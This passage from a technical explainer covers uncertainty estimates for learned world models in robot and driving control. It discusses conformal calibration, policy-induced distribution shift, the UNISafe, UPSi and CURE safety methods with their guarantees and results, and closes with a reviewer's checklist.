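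4. Choose a miss rate α, sort the scores, and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. For a new input, report the interval μ(x) ± q · √v(x).

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 2.4, then q = 2.4, which serves as β.

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof holds however good or bad the network is, and even if v is constant, so a valid conformal interval is no evidence that the epistemic variance is right.

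The proof also limits how small α can be. If α is below 1/(n + 1), k exceeds n and the interval is infinite. A finite interval with a miss rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration examples.

The epistemic term widens the interval mainly where the training data are thin. In the earlier two-feature example, with a noise variance of 1, it widens the interval by 0.5 per cent for a familiar scene and by 41 per cent for a scene in the unseen direction. Kim and colleagues prove that the term vanishes as the information in the features grows, which leaves an interval based on noise alone. On real regression datasets of at most 5,000 examples, they report coverage close to the 90 per cent target and modest gains in efficiency over a version without the epistemic term. The coverage follows from the proof, but only the experiments support the claim that the epistemic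 term adds width where it is useful.

### How a policy breaks exchangeability

A policy that steers towards new states makes the calibration data unrepresentative. Suppose 1 per cent of the calibration states are icy, and the intervals cover 90.8 per cent of outcomes on dry roads but only 10 per cent on ice. Overall coverage is 90 per cent, which is the target. If an updated policy takes a shortcut on which half the states are icy, coverage falls to 50 per cent, although the model and the intervals haven't changed.

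Choosing among many actions also raises the risk that the planner picks an unsafe one. Suppose it considers 100 actions, all unsafe, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the check because its interval misses the true value. The chance that at least one passes is 99.4 per cent, and the planner will choose from those that pass.

Recalibrating on data from the new policy restores coverage until the policy changes again, but collecting that data means running the policy before its intervals are valid. Kim and colleagues point to extensions of conformal prediction for shifted inputs. The standard extension gives more weight to calibration examples that the new policy would encounter more often. It cannot help with a road surface absent from the calibration data, because there are no examples of that surface to weight.

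Successive steps of a drive also depend on one another, so 10,000 transitions from 30 drives provide evidence closer to that of 30 independent observations than to that of 10,000.

### Latent safety filters

A safety filter sits between a policy and a machine and replaces actions that it classifies as unsafe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one called UNISafe on a Dreamer-type world model. It relies on a value function,

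V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

where z is the latent state, z′ is the predicted next one, and ℓ(z) is a margin that is negative in a failure state. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter lets an action through if the next state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise uses a fallback policy that maximises V.

The weakness is that the world model can predict a safe future for an action it knows nothing about. In one example, a simulated car entered a region missing from the training data, and the model's next images showed it somewhere safe. Seo and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of five or ten small predictors on the latent states and compute a disagreement u. They replace the margin with

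min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. Any transition with u above the threshold ε then counts as a failure, and the filter learns to avoid states that lead there.

Seo and colleagues set ε by calibrating on whole trajectories instead of single steps. For a robot that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower, they used 30 held-out trajectories. For each one, they found the value that the disagreement u stays below in 90 per cent of steps, and they took the 28th smallest of these 30 values as ε. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 90 per cent probability that at least 90 per cent of its steps have a disagreement below ε. That probability is an average over possible calibration sets. Their formula implies that the probability for a particular set of 30 varies around this average with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

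The proof therefore limits false alarms on familiar data. It doesn't establish what share of unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch, which is what matters for safety. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they have a statistical assurance for this component only, and no formal guarantee for the whole filter.

They tested the filter in a driving simulation with a known correct answer, using training data that contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. The filter misclassified 5 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. Raising ε by 0.3 increased that share to 56 per cent, so the filter is sensitive to this threshold, which is chosen using only familiar data.

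They also tested filtering on a policy that pulls the middle block from a simulated stack of three, over 1,000 attempts. The table compares UNISafe with a filter that uses only the labelled failures, and with a version of UNISafe that measures u as the variance of the predictors' means.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Time ran out | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
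| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but one attempt in five still failed. The variance of means had the lowest failure rate but left many attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the way it mixes randomness with ignorance.

The calibration trajectories are also recordings, while the filter trains on imagined rollouts of up to 30 steps with no new images. During such rollouts, disagreement can fall while the error grows. Berger and colleagues list this filter among the methods that assume this does not happen. As a safeguard, Seo and colleagues describe a rule that halts the robot when even the fallback action has a disagreement above ε.

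### Predictive safety filters

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* presents UPSi, a filter that works on measured states and plans 9 to 15 steps ahead. At every step, it searches for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. A plan is safe if every state the system could reach obeys the constraints and the plan ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe.

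UPSi does not add β · σ to its predictions. The reachable sets grow only with the environment's noise, and the epistemic variance decides where the filter may use the model at all. For one state component, the test is

noise variance / (noise variance + epistemic variance) ≥ ξ,

with ξ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the experiments. Lost variance is just as harmful here. If the clearance example has a noise level of 0.5 metres, the reference gives a ratio of 0.74, which fails a threshold of 0.9. With 18 per cent of the epistemic variance, the ratio is 0.94 and the state passes.

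The main theorem guarantees that the predicted sets contain every state the real system can reach. It assumes that the dynamics are smooth, with known constants, and that wherever the model passes the test, it has negligible bias and doesn't underestimate the noise. Under further assumptions, including a safe starting controller, a second theorem guarantees that the filter can always find a safe plan if it could at the start. The guarantees depend most on the assumption about bias. That assumption is false if all the members share an error, because the ratio is then close to 1 and the model passes the test despite its bias.

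In a check of the first theorem, all 100,000 simulated runs of a pole on a cart stayed inside the predicted sets. The researchers supplied the true constants and trained the model on plentiful data, so this confirms the geometry but provides little evidence about whether the assumptions hold.

The filter tested in reinforcement learning is simpler. It leaves out the correction for linearisation error, applies the certainty test only to the central prediction, and allows constraint violations at a high penalty. The paper states that these simplifications break the formal guarantees. For the drone, the predicted sets covered only 40 per cent of the probability that the model assigned. The simplified filter still caused fewer constraint violations than an earlier ensemble filter that had no certainty test. During training, the simplified filter failed to find a plan 11 times on a pendulum (against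 142 for the earlier filter), 382 times on the cart and pole (against 3,660) and 430 times on the drone (against 664).

Computation is also an obstacle. Solving took an average of 0.04 to 0.1 seconds for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and 10 to 26 seconds for the drone, which has twelve. The networks had two layers of 16 units each, and a billion-weight model would make every step of this search far slower.

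### A certificate for planning with video models

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026; not the Kim behind CLAPS) presents a method called CURE. The planner generates videos for each action in a fixed set, scores the outcomes and picks a high-scoring action to follow for the whole clip. To judge when a developer can trust this choice, CURE measures support from the training data instead of relying on the model's own uncertainty, because generative models can be confident far from their data.

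The support weight of a policy is α_π(x, a) = π(a | x)/π_b(a | x), the probability that the policy takes action a in scene x divided by the probability that the recorded policy took it. For each fixed action b, the certificate is

Cert_b = (predicted gain of the planner over always taking b) − ε̂ · ‖α_b − α_π‖,

where ε̂ is the model's typical error in scoring actions, estimated on held-out clips, and the double bars denote a root mean square over the training data. The model passes if Cert_b is above −τ for every b, where τ is a tolerance.

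Suppose there are two actions, the planner always takes the first, and ε̂ = 0.05. If the recorded policy took each action half the time, the second term of the certificate is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If it took the second action only 1 per cent of the time, the term is about 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The model must then predict a much larger advantage for the first action before the certificate justifies ignoring the second.

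The underlying theorem bounds regret, the average shortfall compared with the best action. It requires independent clips and the standard conditions for inferring an action's effects from recorded data, which fail if a hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes. The certificate replaces the theorem's unknown quantities with estimates. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues state that it holds with high probability, with the proof in their supplement. A certified planner can still cause harm, because the certificate compares it with fixed actions and does not limit the chance of a collision. When every available action is dangerous, a planner that picks the least bad one can be certified.

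Most experiments used a video model with 28 million weights and 20 random seeds, with regret scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1. In a simulated task in which a robot pushes blocks on a table, the method certified 22 per cent of decisions, which had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Video quality did not identify low-regret decisions. The 22 per cent of decisions whose videos best matched the real ones pixel by pixel had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. With CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video model, certified decisions had a regret of 0.016 and the others 0.245.

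They also compared CURE with a rule that, much like the β · σ bound, scores each action by a lower bound from an ensemble of ten world models. The CURE results in the table include reweighting the training data and collecting new clips where support is missing, but not CURE's last step, which generates extra videos for each action. Both methods had the same data and generated four videos per action.

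| Share of recorded clips with unusual actions | Ensemble of ten | CURE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.428 | 0.385 |
| 5% | 0.236 | 0.192 |
| 25% | 0.127 | 0.121 |

CURE did better with a single model, although the gap almost disappears when the data cover the actions well. With 16 videos per action, the full procedure lowered its regret further, to 0.178 in the 5 per cent case and 0.107 in the 25 per cent case. The researchers describe the two approaches as complementary. A β · σ rule could use CURE's support weights to identify actions for which a small σ should not be trusted. This combination seems sensible, but nobody has tested it.

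### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can run the following checks in order and stop at the first failure, since the later checks depend on the earlier ones passing.

| Check | What the developer should provide | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quantity | A σ for the quantity in the safety rule, such as clearance in metres | The only σ describes latent states or pixels |
| 2. Reference | Networks trained separately from the start, at several smaller sizes | The members share a trunk or a pretrained checkpoint |
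| 3. Verdicts | The same check run with the reference σ, on actions close to the limit | The check accepts actions that it rejects with the reference σ |
| 4. Scale | Variance ratios for each kind of situation, including some left out of training | The ratios differ, so no single multiplier works |
| 5. Shared error | True errors from repeated simulator runs | Large errors where both the method and the reference have a small σ |
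| 6. Horizon | σ and true error at every step of the longest rollout in use | σ levels off or falls while the error grows |
| 7. Calibration data | The number of independent trajectories and the policy that produced them | The policy has changed since, or there are fewer than 1/α − 1 trajectories |
| 8. Planner | Coverage on the actions the planner actually chose | Coverage is lower than on randomly chosen actions |
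| 9. Proof | A list of the theorem's assumptions beside the code that runs | The code omits a term, or nobody has tested an assumption |
| 10. Rejection | What the machine does after a rejection, and how long the check takes | There is no safe fallback, or the answer arrives too late |
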